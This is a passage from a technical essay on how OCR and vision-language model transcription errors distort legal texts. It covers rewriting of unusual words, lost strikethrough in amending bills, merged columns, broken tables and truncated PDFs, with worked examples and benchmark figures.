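Lasandi and Jayatilleke (2026), in *SINHALEGAL*, used Google Document AI to extract the text of Sri Lankan Acts and Bills in Sinhala. Mean confidence across all the documents they downloaded was 0.967 for Acts and 0.950 for Bills. They then corrected 1,206 documents by hand, typing in some words that the software had failed to identify. In a sample of 100 documents, the raw text had a character error rate (CER) of 24.07% when compared with the corrected text.

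Much of the difference comes from surplus text rather than misread characters, so the confidence scores did not fail as badly as it suggests. The raw text in the sample was about 150,000 characters longer than the corrected text, which had 1.1 million. Surplus text, such as footers, repeated titles, seals and stray symbols, accounts for more than half of the character error rate (CER). The rest still suggests many errors.

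Lasandi and Jayatilleke also excluded 96 Acts from three years because double-sided printing had caused severe OCR errors. They left out documents over 50 pages and those with tables or several columns as well. *MILPaC* (2023), a translation benchmark for Indian legal texts, similarly omits Acts in old typefaces that OCR had failed to read. Quality measurements of such datasets therefore leave out some of the worst scans. Developers who process hundreds of millions of PDFs can't examine each one this closely, and may well keep documents like these.

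### Why average error rates don't count reversed rules

No published study appears to count how often OCR loses or alters negations in scanned laws, or to give an error rate for modal verbs and figures together. Card's table for "shall" comes closest. Multiplying a collection's average character error rate by the number of operative words would not give a reliable estimate, because errors are not spread evenly.

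Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009), in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, give a simple example. A page with 1,000 five-letter words and 90% of its characters correct could have anywhere from 500 to 900 correct words, depending on whether the errors are scattered or bunched together. They also compared OCR text from two British Library newspaper collections with passages that typists had entered twice:

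| Correctly extracted | 19th-century newspapers | Burney Collection (17th and 18th centuries) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| All words | 78% | 65% |
| Significant words | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Capitalised significant words | 63.4% | 47.4% |
| Number groups | 64.1% | 59.3% |

These figures are close to the best case because the team chose some of the clearest passages on each page and avoided tables. More than a third of the numbers in the 19th-century newspapers were still wrong.

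"Significant words" excludes about 150 very common words, such as "the" and "it". OCR read both significant words and numbers less accurately than words overall, so it must have read the common words more accurately. "Not" is usually on lists of common words, so OCR probably read it correctly more often than the average word in these newspapers. "Shall" is usually on those lists too, but OCR misread at least a third of its occurrences in the HeinOnline part of COFEA.

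We can't infer the error rate for "not" from the 34% rate for "shall". If errors were independent and equally likely on every letter, each letter would have about an 8% chance of being wrong, and 22% of the "not"s would contain an error. But much of the damage to "shall" comes from the long s, which "not" doesn't contain.

Tanner and colleagues wanted to know how well people could search the newspapers, and searches generally ignore very common words, known as stop words. Smith's word error rates for Tesseract, 2.6% to 5%, also exclude stop words. Excluding them makes sense for a search engine, but they include many of the words that matter most in a rule.

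An average character error rate (CER) can also include errors that have nothing to do with misread letters. In *The Old Bailey and OCR*, Ughetta and Kernighan tested three commercial OCR services on about 182,000 page images of London court proceedings from 1674 to 1913. The median CERs, measured against human transcriptions, ranged from 17.3% to 23.6%. But on one two-column page, Microsoft's service had a CER of 12% and Google's had 77%, while on a page without columns, Microsoft's had 61% and Google's had 11%. These differences probably come largely from the order in which the services put the text, since a correctly recognised "not" still adds to the CER if it is in the wrong place.

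Ughetta and Kernighan published their code and data for the Old Bailey material, so these errors could be counted directly. Someone could align the OCR text with the transcriptions and check every "not", "shall" and number. Trial reports differ from statutes, but they contain the same words in similar type. The Old Bailey project puts the accuracy of its transcriptions at well over 99%, which may not be enough for very rare errors, so a person would still have to compare each apparent reversal of meaning with the page image.

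## Transcription models that rewrite what they read

When conventional OCR outputs a wrong word, it is usually because the letters look similar or because the word is in a dictionary. A vision-language model (VLM) can also output a wrong word because it fits the sentence. When a page has a misspelled, archaic or unusual word, the model sometimes replaces it with a more plausible one. Researchers call this rewriting. It can repair text that a bad scan has damaged, but if a legislature did write something unusual, rewriting can turn it into a more ordinary rule.

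### How a plausible word beats the printed one

A VLM combines an encoder, which converts the page image into numbers, with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. To transcribe a page, it repeatedly assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of the most probable, until it reaches the end of the page. Each probability depends on both the image and the text it has output so far.

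Suppose a report mentions a "denturist", a person who makes and fits dentures. The image alone might make "denturist" 50 times as probable as "dentist", while the rest of the sentence alone might make "dentist" 1,000 times as probable as "denturist", because it is a much more common word. Together these give odds of 20 to 1 for "dentist", so the model outputs the wrong word even though the print is legible. If a sharper image favoured "denturist" by 5,000 to 1, the odds would be 5 to 1 for the right word. A VLM's training on text and images has a similar effect, though the model doesn't calculate two separate sets of odds.

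Models seem to rely more on language when they have less visual detail. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes tests of DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that compresses each page image into relatively few tokens. In its smallest mode, the model's precision fell to 19.84% on pages without meaningful words. Faint or low-resolution scans may similarly make models rely more on language.

### Rewriting in a public inquiry report

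The "denturist" example is real and comes from the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, which compares nine conversion tools on the 317-page final report of the Canadian inquiry into the April 2020 shootings in Nova Scotia. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, compared about 70,000 words of running text and checked the apparent errors against the page.

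| Tool | Printed | Output | Runs with this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | denturist | dentist | 7 of 7 |
| Mistral OCR | Portapique (a place) | Portuguese | 5 of 5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | disserved | dissolved | at least 1 of 5 |
| Equalify Reflow | Highway 4 | Highway 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Equalify Reflow | reading about the shootings | hearing about the shootings | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | enable theme to provide | enable them to provide | the only run with the original prompt |

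Marker made the same seven changes in every run. Seven words in 70,000 is a word error rate (WER) of 0.01%, far too low for any quality filter to detect. Several of the changes corrected typos, such as "theme" for "them", but Marker also changed "denturist", which was correct. Equalify Reflow, in which the language model Claude edits a first draft against the page image, paraphrased different phrases in different runs, and in one run it paraphrased nothing.

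ABBYY FineReader, the only conventional OCR program in the comparison, didn't reword anything. It made seven errors, all in accented or non-English letters, and six of them disappeared once the consortium added French to the program's language settings. The test document was clean and modern, so the result doesn't show that conventional OCR would do as well on old scans.

### FaithC4

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithC4, the largest controlled test of rewriting. It has 1,455 single-page documents, with 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. Each page contains ordinary web text with some words altered, rendered in legible 9-point type. Systems had to reproduce the altered words exactly.

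Lee and colleagues altered the words in three ways. Scrambling shuffled the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Random substitution replaced every letter, giving strings like "xkpmewqi". Visual substitution used lookalike letters, as in "stsndord". Chinese has no spaces between words, so they altered four-character blocks instead and left out scrambling. About 5% of the characters changed in every version.

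The 15 systems included eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised for OCR and two conventional OCR systems. On English pages, the altered words raised WER by at most 0.72 percentage points for the conventional systems, 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised VLMs and up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose ones. The groups' results overlap a good deal. For example, scrambled words raised WER by 3.42 points for olmOCR 2, a specialised model, and by 1.94 points for the general-purpose GPT-5.4-mini.

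Gemini-3-Flash, another general-purpose VLM, got worse by no more than 0.23 points in English, and none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original word. So VLMs don't inevitably rewrite the text they transcribe.

Lee and colleagues report that the systems rank in the same order in all three languages, but the pattern is much more approximate outside English. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, made slightly fewer errors on the altered Chinese pages than on the originals. In Korean, random letters reduced Tesseract's accuracy more than any other system's, though Tesseract already got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages.

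### How often the models rewrote a word

Lee and colleagues sort the systems' outputs for scrambled English words into four categories. They class 58.63% of olmOCR 2's outputs as "rewritten", meaning that the model output the original word instead of the scrambled one. In their discussion, they treat this figure as a share of all scrambled words. But the four categories add up to 100% for every system and none is for correct readings, so if they covered all scrambled words, Tesseract would have misread every one. Since 7.3% of the words were scrambled, its WER would have risen by about 7 points, but it rose by 0.17 points.

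The percentages must therefore be shares of the errors. Lee, Mohta and colleagues' *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an earlier and smaller version of the study, has a similar table that explicitly covers only failed readings.

To estimate how often each system rewrote a scrambled word, we can multiply its error rate on those words by the share of errors that restored the original:

| System | Type | Scrambled words misread | Errors that restored the original | Estimated rewriting rate |
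|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | conventional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general VLM | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | 1.15% | 16.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general VLM | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR VLM | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general VLM | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR 2 | OCR VLM | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general VLM | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

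By this estimate olmOCR 2 rewrote about one scrambled word in 35, rather than more than half of them.

### Errors in unaltered words

Lee and colleagues also found that scrambling some words on a page led models to misread others. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original pages and 2.93% of the untouched words on scrambled pages, a 7.3-fold increase and the largest they report for a general-purpose model. By the same calculation, the error rate for olmOCR 2 rose about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled, so olmOCR 2 would misread about 21 of the other 555.

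This would be worrying for statutes, because a damaged word in one line could cause the model to mistranscribe an intact "not" elsewhere on the page. The study doesn't give error rates for particular words, so it can't show whether this happened.

The measured size of the effect may also be wrong. For all 15 systems, the error rate on scrambled words was 1.1 to 1.5 times the rate on untouched words, a surprisingly small difference. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues highlighted single words and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. It failed to reproduce 31% of the scrambled words exactly, but only 4% of the untouched ones. The tasks differ, so the figures needn't agree, but the software that compared each transcription with its page may sometimes have assigned an error to a neighbouring word. If so, errors spread less than the study suggests, and the rewriting rates in the table are too low.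 Even if all of olmOCR 2's errors on these pages had been on scrambled words, though, it would have rewritten at most about 30% of them.

### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues used the highlighted-word test to study what happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 36 successive layers. They used cosine similarity to compare the model's internal numbers for each altered word with those for the original word. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They also measured how much attention the model gave to the part of the image containing the word.

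Through the first 13 layers, the numbers for altered and original words were almost identical, with a similarity above 0.999. By the last layer, the average similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for words with lookalike letters and 0.32 for random strings. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the lookalike cases. It restored none of the words replaced by random strings, presumably because a random string doesn't resemble any particular word.

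Rewriting doesn't seem to come from ignoring the altered word. In an early layer, the model gave scrambled words about twice as much attention as the originals. But rewriting was closely related to similarity in the last layer. Of the 20 rewritten words, 19 were in the quarter of cases with the highest similarity, where the model rewrote about 19% of the words. (Lee and colleagues give 4.66% for this quarter, but that is 19 out of all 409 cases.)

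The paper concludes that rewriting happens when an alteration hardly changes the model's internal representation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it comes from the last layer, which the model uses to choose the first token of its answer. If the model is about to output the same word for the original and altered text, the numbers in that layer should be similar anyway. The test doesn't show why some alterations had so little effect.

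The model rewrote short words more often:

| Length of scrambled word | Cases | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 letters | 66 | 7.6% |
| 5 letters | 72 | 8.3% |
| 6 letters | 70 | 10.0% |
| 7 letters | 63 | 3.2% |
| 8 or more letters | 138 | 0% |

"Shall", "must", "unless" and "except" all have four to six letters. But these percentages come from only 20 rewritten words in one model, so the exact cutoff may not hold for other models.

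The model sometimes output a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. In an article about disruptive innovation, it read "Leonardo" as "innovation" under all three kinds of alteration. An error like this in a contract or statute could replace one defined term with another.

### Words and figures that FaithC4 didn't alter

Lee and colleagues altered only words of at least four letters and excluded anything containing a digit. FaithC4 therefore doesn't measure how models treat an altered "not", "no", "may" or "30". The higher rates for short words are a reason to test these, but we can't assume the pattern extends to three-letter words. "Not" is so short and common that models may handle it differently.

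Most of the alterations in FaithC4 also produce nonsense words, whereas the errors that reverse rules usually involve real ones. A model may copy "prbolem" and still correct a real word that doesn't fit its sentence. Gemini-3-Flash rewrote no scrambled English words in FaithC4, but a later version, Gemini Flash 3.5, changed "theme" to "them" in the inquiry report. A low rewriting rate in FaithC4 is encouraging but doesn't mean that a model will copy an unexpected "not".

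In one test, Lee and colleagues used 150 real product-compliance PDFs and asked for ten-character product codes that no model could guess from context. VLMs that worked directly from the page images had a median F1 score of 68.6%. When an OCR system transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked out the codes, the median was 93.5%. Part of the difference may come from Claude being better at finding codes. Still, docket numbers and section references are also hard to guess from context, so small VLMs may have similar trouble with them.

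### Familiar passages

Models may be more likely to rewrite a passage they have memorized. In *PAR*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this with GlitchText, a set of familiar passages containing deliberate errors. They found that vision-language models tended to reproduce the passage from memory instead of transcribing the image. The models also relied less on the image as their output got longer, so words near the end of a long page may be more likely to be rewritten.

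Constitutions, scripture and much-quoted statutes are familiar in the same way. A model transcribing the Wicked Bible might well restore its missing "not". That would be a false record of what the printers produced, though most readers would welcome the correction. A model could also replace a deliberate amendment to a well-known law with the old wording, if the old wording appeared much more often in its training data than the new.

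### Eighteenth-century print

In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM, with TrOCR, a model built specifically for OCR. They fine-tuned both models on about 195,000 images of single lines, then tested them on about 10,000 lines of historical English print.

Qwen was more accurate than TrOCR, with a character error rate (CER) of 0.60% against 1.05% and a word error rate (WER) of 2.5% against 3.9%. But some of its errors were fluent and changed the meaning. It turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", which almost reverses the statement, and "tarded not the execution" into "seemed not the execution". "Tarded" is probably the end of "retarded", split across two lines, and the model received only one line at a time.

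Qwen modernised some spellings too, such as "imploy" to "employ" and "Antient" to "Ancient". TrOCR's errors tended to follow the letter shapes more closely. It could also garble a longer stretch when it lost its place, as when it turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards", an error any reader would notice.

TrOCR and Qwen both produced many real-word errors, and the overall proportions didn't clearly differ. TrOCR, for example, read "inequality to fulfil" as "incapable to fulfil". The evidence that Qwen's substitutions are more dangerous comes mainly from selected examples. Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh the risk even for demanding editorial work, if editors know what kinds of errors to expect.

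Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI are collaborating on a larger project, FineBooks, and plan to use such models to reprocess public-domain collections of old books. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* ranks models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes of the 18th and 19th centuries, which experts transcribed by hand. It scores each transcription twice, once requiring the long s (ſ) and once accepting a modern s.

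According to Plushcap's summary of the FineBooks announcement, the best model, dots.mocr, was 97.6% accurate on the more lenient score. The summary describes current models as generally suitable for improving large training sets but not for scholarly transcription, because they often modernise the long s and joined letters.

Modernising the long s probably helps training data, because a model that outputs "shall" where earlier OCR produced "fhall" makes those rules readable again. But the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are plausible words, and natural history texts contain few rules to test.

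### Invented text on blank pages

VLMs can also produce text when there is nothing to transcribe. Hugging Face found that RolmOCR, the VLM it used for FinePDFs, sometimes wrote fluent paragraphs for pages that were blank or mostly pictures. For one page with only decorative handwriting, it produced three paragraphs about how a "network of connections" represents modern society.

This happened on about 0.1% of pages. RolmOCR processed 368.8 million files, so even at one page per file it would have invented text for about 370,000 pages. Most PDFs are longer. The invented passages all began with "The". Hugging Face used this pattern to find suspect pages, then had another VLM check whether each one was blank or purely graphic, and dropped those that were.

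The example is a bland essay that is easy to tell apart from a statute, but it would still be out of place between two sections of an ordinance. The filter also depended on a quirk of one model. Hugging Face warns that VLMs can produce made-up names and tables that are hard to detect. The FineBooks leaderboard scores nearly empty pages separately because models differ most on them, and some models that transcribe ordinary text well produce a lot of made-up text there.

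### What olmOCR learned from

Models can rewrite text because of their training data as well as their knowledge of language. Poznanski and colleagues trained the first olmOCR on 250,000 pages that GPT-4o had transcribed from web PDFs and scanned public-domain books. About 11% of the pages were legal documents. GPT-4o received any text stored in the PDF along with the page image, which should have reduced its errors on born-digital files, though not necessarily on scans.

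Nobody appears to have published a count of how often GPT-4o changed the wording on those pages, so we don't know how much rewriting olmOCR could have learned from them.

In FaithC4, olmOCR 2 and LightOnOCR-2 had the highest shares of rewriting among their errors. LightOnOCR was also trained mainly on transcriptions from a much larger model. This fits the idea that models inherit rewriting from the models that transcribed their training data, but two systems are weak evidence, and both started from models that already strongly favored likely wording. *olmOCR 2* (2025) also reports training on synthetic pages with known correct text, but this evidently didn't eliminate rewriting.

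### Reducing rewriting

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues tried this with two general-purpose models, and the extra errors from altered words fell by roughly 30 to 50%. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B's WER rose by 1.07 points on scrambled pages, instead of 2.04. But its WER on unaltered pages went up from 0.29% to 0.66%, so the instruction would slightly worsen the transcription of a collection of mostly clean pages.

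The DAISY Consortium had better results on its inquiry report when it instructed Gemini to copy the text character by character, including obvious errors. The instruction reduced Gemini's changes from four to between zero and two per run. The remaining changes varied from run to run and affected only grammar and the spelling of Mi'kmaq names.

Larger models aren't necessarily more faithful. Averaged over the three kinds of alteration in FaithC4, Qwen3-VL's word error rate rose by 0.94 points at 2 billion parameters, 1.92 at 4 billion and 1.38 at 30 billion.

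Researchers can also intervene while the model is running. Yao and colleagues disturb its information about word positions and redirect its attention to the image when it appears overconfident. This reduced CER by 12% without retraining.

Training has produced larger gains. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, trained two small VLMs on 14,400 pages, two-fifths of which contained altered words. Each model transcribed each page several times, and training reinforced the better attempts. On altered pages, an attempt's score depended partly on how many altered words it reproduced exactly. A second copy of the model, given the correct text, also provided token-by-token guidance, which the team reduced as the first copy improved.

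| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B: altered words reproduced exactly (CHAOS-Bench) | 4.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B: correction rate (GlitchText; lower is better) | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B: altered words reproduced exactly (CHAOS-Bench) | 2.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B: correction rate (GlitchText; lower is better) | 8.3% | 3.6% |

CHAOS-Bench consists of 500 pages from academic papers with corrupted characters in realistic layouts. The models' low scores before training reflect misread and missing words as well as rewritten ones. Training made both models more faithful to the text and also improved their scores on a general test of document transcription, but they still failed to reproduce about 40% of the altered words.

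### Ordinary and unusual rules

Rewriting probably improves the transcriptions of most old statutes. Where a scan or an earlier OCR run has produced "fhall be fined" or "fix months", only one reading makes sense, and a VLM is likely to find it.

The risk is highest when a rule departs from a familiar pattern. For example, if a model left out the accidental "not" in the 2007 Arkansas marriage law, it would produce the law that legislators intended instead of the one they passed. A model could also change "not less than 7 days" in the Class Action Fairness Act to "not more than 7 days" without anyone knowing, even though federal judges disagreed over that correction.

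Transcription models may also replace outdated rules in old laws with modern ones. For example, if a 1950 statute sets the voting age at 21 and the figure is smudged, a model could write 18 because most modern text gives that age. This is a guess, since FaithC4 excluded figures and the other studies don't test outdated rules.

When a model rewrites text, its errors also tend to favour common wording, whereas misread letters can produce all sorts of results. If a model replaces an unusual 3-day notice period with the usual 30 days, the training set gains another copy of a rule it already contains many times and may lose its only record of the exception. So a VLM could reduce the total number of errors in a legal collection and still make the unusual rules in it less reliable.

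Researchers could test this directly by printing real provisions with a "not" added or removed, "may" and "shall" exchanged, or a time limit changed, and counting how often each model outputs the more common version. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) describes a partly similar test for ancient Greek, which changes the order of the words but leaves each word intact, so spelling gives no clue to the change. No published study appears to have tested models this way on laws.

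## Lost formatting, merged columns and missing passages

An extraction tool can read every character on a page correctly and still produce the wrong rule. It can lose a strikethrough that marks a sentence as no longer law, or separate an exception from the rule it limits.

### Repealed words that look like law

When a bill amends existing law, many American legislatures strike through the text it deletes and underline the text it adds. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (Bansal, Jindal and Wang, 2026), a study of converting bills to structured text, includes "a struck word left standing" among the small errors that can change what a bill proposes.

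The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 66* (2025) changed how the state's Industrial Commission notifies people of hearings in workers' compensation cases. The old law, available as Justia's *Section 72-713* (2023), required the commission to deliver notices in person or send them by registered or certified mail. The bill struck out those methods, along with two sentences about service by mail and proof of service, and added three subsections. Plain extraction ignores both kinds of line, so the output contains all seven of these provisions as if they were equally valid:

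| Provision in the extracted text | Marking in the bill | In force from 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The commission gives at least ten days' written notice | none | yes |
| Notice goes by personal service, or by registered or certified mail | struck | no |
| Service by mail is complete once the notice is posted | struck | no |
| The commission's files must contain proof of service | struck | no |
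| Parties with a lawyer receive notice by email | underlined | yes |
| Parties without a lawyer receive notice by certified mail | underlined | yes |
| Parties without a lawyer may switch to email | underlined | yes |

The governor signed the bill on 13 March 2025, according to the Idaho Legislature's bill history, *H0066* (2025). The current section, in Counsel Stack's *§ 72-713* (2026), contains only the four provisions marked "yes".

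A careful reader might notice that the extracted text gives two sets of delivery methods, but could easily reconcile them by taking email as a special rule for people with lawyers. Nothing in the text suggests that the duty to file proof of service was repealed. The text is even more misleading because the repealed sentences come straight after the bill's introductory words, "amended to read as follows". Idaho has never had the combination of rules that the extracted text describes.

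The word error rate (WER) for this text is close to zero when compared with all the words printed in the bill, but 109% when compared with the law in force. The extracted text contains the 66 words of the section now in force, excluding its heading and subsection numbers, plus 72 repealed words, which count as errors in the second comparison.

Losing strikethrough formatting within a sentence tends to cause more obvious damage. The Idaho Legislature's *S1155* (2017), a bill on administrative procedure, replaced parts of the definition of "contested case". The extracted definition begins "a proceeding an adjudication arising out of an agency action in which results", which readers are unlikely to mistake for finished law. The extracted text of House Bill 66 is more misleading because that bill mostly deleted and added whole sentences.

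Bansal and colleagues point out that a bill is only a proposal, so an error in a copy doesn't corrupt the enacted statute. A training set may well also contain clean copies of the old and new sections. Nobody appears to have counted how many bills in training sets have lost their strikethrough formatting, or how often clean copies of the law outnumber them.

### Why the strike disappears

A PDF usually stores a struck-through word as two separate instructions, one to draw the word and one to draw a thin line, and only their positions connect them. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) explains how software can use those positions to identify the formatting. A line across the middle of the letters is a strikethrough, a line at their base is an underline, and a filled rectangle behind them is a highlight. The software has to check each letter separately,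 because extraction tools often merge struck and ordinary words into one stretch of text.

Plain extraction skips this step. Zhao and colleagues tested plain extraction on 126 formatted passages from ParseBench, a public benchmark for document conversion. All the passages came from PDFs created digitally rather than scanned.

| Formatting | Passages | Text located by plain extraction | Formatting recovered by plain extraction | Formatting recovered by PyMuPDF4LLM |
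|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikethrough | 27 | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| Highlight | 18 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Bold | 34 | 31 | 0 | 23 |
| Italic | 47 | 40 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 126 | 107 | 0 | 65 |

The score of 107 out of 126 understates how well plain extraction found the words, because 18 of the passages weren't in their PDFs' stored text at all. It found 107 of the 108 passages it could have. A check for missing words alone would have given it an almost perfect score.

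PyMuPDF4LLM, a tool that produces text with simple formatting marks, recovered 19 of the 27 strikethroughs, so most of the loss is avoidable. However, later processing steps also have to preserve the marks. When Hugging Face compared extraction tools for FinePDFs, it converted any formatted output to plain text. It used only the layout model from Docling, which presumably doesn't record a line through a single sentence. The benchmark passages didn't include underlines, but a program that ignores strikethroughs will probably ignore underlines too.

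The stored characters can also differ from the ones a reader sees. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that a PDF can draw one letter while a separate table supplies a different one for extraction.

### Struck words in a scanned bill

OCR software can also misread words that have been struck through. A draft of House Bill 66, the Idaho Legislature's *An Act Relating to Worker's Compensation* (2024), has a text layer that appears to be OCR output. The word "commission" is correct in the sentence that the bill keeps, but it becomes "eoffiffiission" in the sentences that the bill deletes, where "service", "copy" and "records" also become "serviee", "eopy" and "reeords". The line through each "c" evidently made it look like an "e".

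Underlining damaged the new subsection numbers in a similar way. The first, "(1)", became "fil", and the other three all became "ill". A reference elsewhere to subsection (3) would therefore match no subsection number in the extracted text.

The misspellings are useful here because they cluster in the repealed text. A spelling checker, or a vision-language model (VLM) that tends to output plausible words, would probably change "serviee" back to "service". This would lower the character error rate (CER) but hide the legal error by removing the only sign that the sentence was struck. The misspellings aren't a reliable guide, though, because struck phrases with no "c" in them, such as "last known address", were extracted correctly.

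### Colour, highlighting and tracked changes

Strikethrough is rare in ordinary policies. Zhao and colleagues found manually struck text in 35 of 6,462 Word documents from a public collection of policies and procedures. Deliberate red text or highlighting appeared in 32.8% of the documents, and in 10.3% it marked a sentence that imposed an obligation.

To measure how this loss affects a reader, the team gave 76 of the documents to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to list the requirements that the author had singled out for attention. The correct answers were the requirements in red or highlighted text. The model reached an F1 score of 0.69 with the team's own parser, which keeps such marks and labels their likely meaning, compared with 0.15 with Docling's output and 0.075 with plain text. With Docling's output, the model also guessed, and wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked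 requirements, compared with 1.1% with the team's parser.

Removing strikethrough alone did not measurably change those scores. The question was about red and highlighted text, so this result isn't evidence that strikethrough is unimportant in law. The experiment also tested a model reading a document to answer a question, not a model learning from the document in pretraining.

Word's tracked changes resemble an amending bill more closely, because the file stores deleted and inserted text separately. Zhao and colleagues examined 28 recorded revisions. Plain-text extraction lost the value altogether in 16 of them and returned only the old value in 3. If a policy had raised a notice period from 14 days to 30, returning only the old value would leave "14 days" in an ordinary sentence.

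### Text in the wrong order

Columns are a common source of order errors, since a PDF need not store its text in the order that people read it. Here are two invented rules, printed side by side:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| 12. The keeper shall not | 13. The warden may |
| admit visitors after dusk. | open the gate at any hour. |

A tool that reads straight across the page produces "12. The keeper shall not 13. The warden may admit visitors after dusk. open the gate at any hour." The beginning and end are visibly broken, but "The warden may admit visitors after dusk" reads as a complete rule that appears in neither column. Merged columns usually produce nonsense, as they apparently did with "vegetative electron microscopy", but legal sentences are so similar in structure that halves of two rules will sometimes fit together.

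Text in the margin can end up inside a sentence. House Bill 66 has a number beside every line, and plain extraction attaches each one to the last word of its line, giving "hereby6" and "give8". "Certified", which is split across two lines, becomes "cer-10 tified". These errors are easy to spot, but if line 8 had ended with "within 30" and the next had begun with "days", the output would have been "within 308 days". A raised footnote number can also change a time limit. If the tool loses the raised position of the 1 in "30¹ days", the limit becomes 301 days.

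Removing such numbers is hard because page designs vary. Citeblog's *The Thomson Reuters Errata Notice*, an article on how American courts publish their decisions, compares two federal appeals courts. The Second Circuit double-spaces its opinions and numbers the lines, while the Seventh Circuit uses single spacing and no line numbers. A cleaning rule written for Second Circuit opinions could delete genuine figures from Seventh Circuit opinions.

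Footnotes interrupt sentences that run from one page to the next. If the main text of a page ends with "The officer shall not" and the next page begins with "disclose the record", a tool that reads each page from top to bottom puts any footnotes between the two phrases. "Disclose the record" is then separated from "shall not" and reads like an instruction.

An exception can also become attached to the wrong rule. Take section 14, "The officer shall not disclose the record unless the court orders it", followed by section 15, "The register shall remain open to the public." If the exception is on a line of its own and the tool places it after section 15, the result is:

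- The officer shall not disclose the record.
- The register shall remain open to the public unless the court orders it.

Both sentences are fluent, apart from some stray punctuation, but both are wrong. The first ban has become absolute, and a court has gained the power to close a public register. No word is missing, so comparing vocabulary or word counts would not reveal the error. The character error rate (CER) does reflect the move, because it counts the 27 characters as deleted in one place and inserted in another. On a page of 2,000 characters, this adds about 2.7 percentage points to the CER, far more than a lost "not" would. But a harmless change in the position of a page header could add as much.

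### Tables of limits

In a table, the meaning of a figure depends on its row and column. Suppose a table in a traffic regulation gives cars a speed limit of 30 in town and 60 on open roads. For lorries, the town cell is blank because they may not enter towns, and the open-road limit is 50. An extraction tool that skips blank cells outputs "Car 30 60 Lorry 50". A reader who matches the figures to the headings from left to right will conclude that lorries may drive through town at 50.

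Hugging Face extracted the tables in FinePDFs with rules of thumb, and many came out with misaligned columns or missing headers. The team trained small models on text with the tables left as they were, cleaned or removed, then compared the models' test scores. Removing every table gave the highest scores. But only two of the tests required any understanding of tables, so the team chose the second-best option and cleaned only the tables that seemed broken.

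That was probably the better choice for law. Many regulations put their limits in a table and say little more in the main text than that nobody may exceed them. Without the table, the text still requires compliance but no longer specifies the limits. A badly aligned table is worse in one respect, because it can show a specific limit that is wrong.

### Files cut short

Sometimes the end of a document never reaches the extraction tool. Until March 2025, Common Crawl saved only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. Hugging Face reports that 25.6% of PDFs in one 2023 crawl were incomplete, compared with about 2% of HTML files. PDFs are cut off more often because they often contain large images and fonts.

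Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, reports that Common Crawl then raised the limit to five mebibytes. The share of truncated PDFs fell from 25.7% in the February crawl to 6.8% in March, and the share of truncated HTML files fell from 2.2% to 0.04%. The change didn't restore the missing parts of files in older crawls, which developers still use.

Truncation probably affects scanned laws more than born-digital ones. If each page image takes up 100 kilobytes, the old limit allows only about ten pages, while a born-digital statute of the same length might fit completely. A PDF normally keeps an index of its contents at the end, so some programs reject a truncated file as corrupt and extract nothing, while others rebuild the index and extract whatever pages remain.

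Hugging Face tried to download complete copies of 303 million truncated PDFs for its FinePDFs dataset. It retrieved 162 million files, of which 137 million were PDFs, and merged these with the files that were already complete. FinePDFs therefore mostly lost whole documents rather than their last pages. The success rate was much lower for older crawls because many of the links no longer worked, so superseded laws and old policies may be especially likely to be missing.

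A few truncated files may still have passed as complete. Common Crawl's index didn't record truncation before November 2019, so for earlier crawls Hugging Face looked for files of exactly the maximum size. This test misses files cut short by a dropped connection or a download that took too long.

### What the end of a statute contains

The last part of a law often contains the provisions that limit the rest. British Acts usually put definitions, the starting date and the territory covered near the end, before the schedules, which contain detailed rules. American bills often end with the effective date.

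House Bill 66 is far too short to have reached Common Crawl's limit, but it shows what different cuts would do:

| Last part to survive | What is missing | How the text then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Subsection (4) | Section 2 | The new rules have no starting date |
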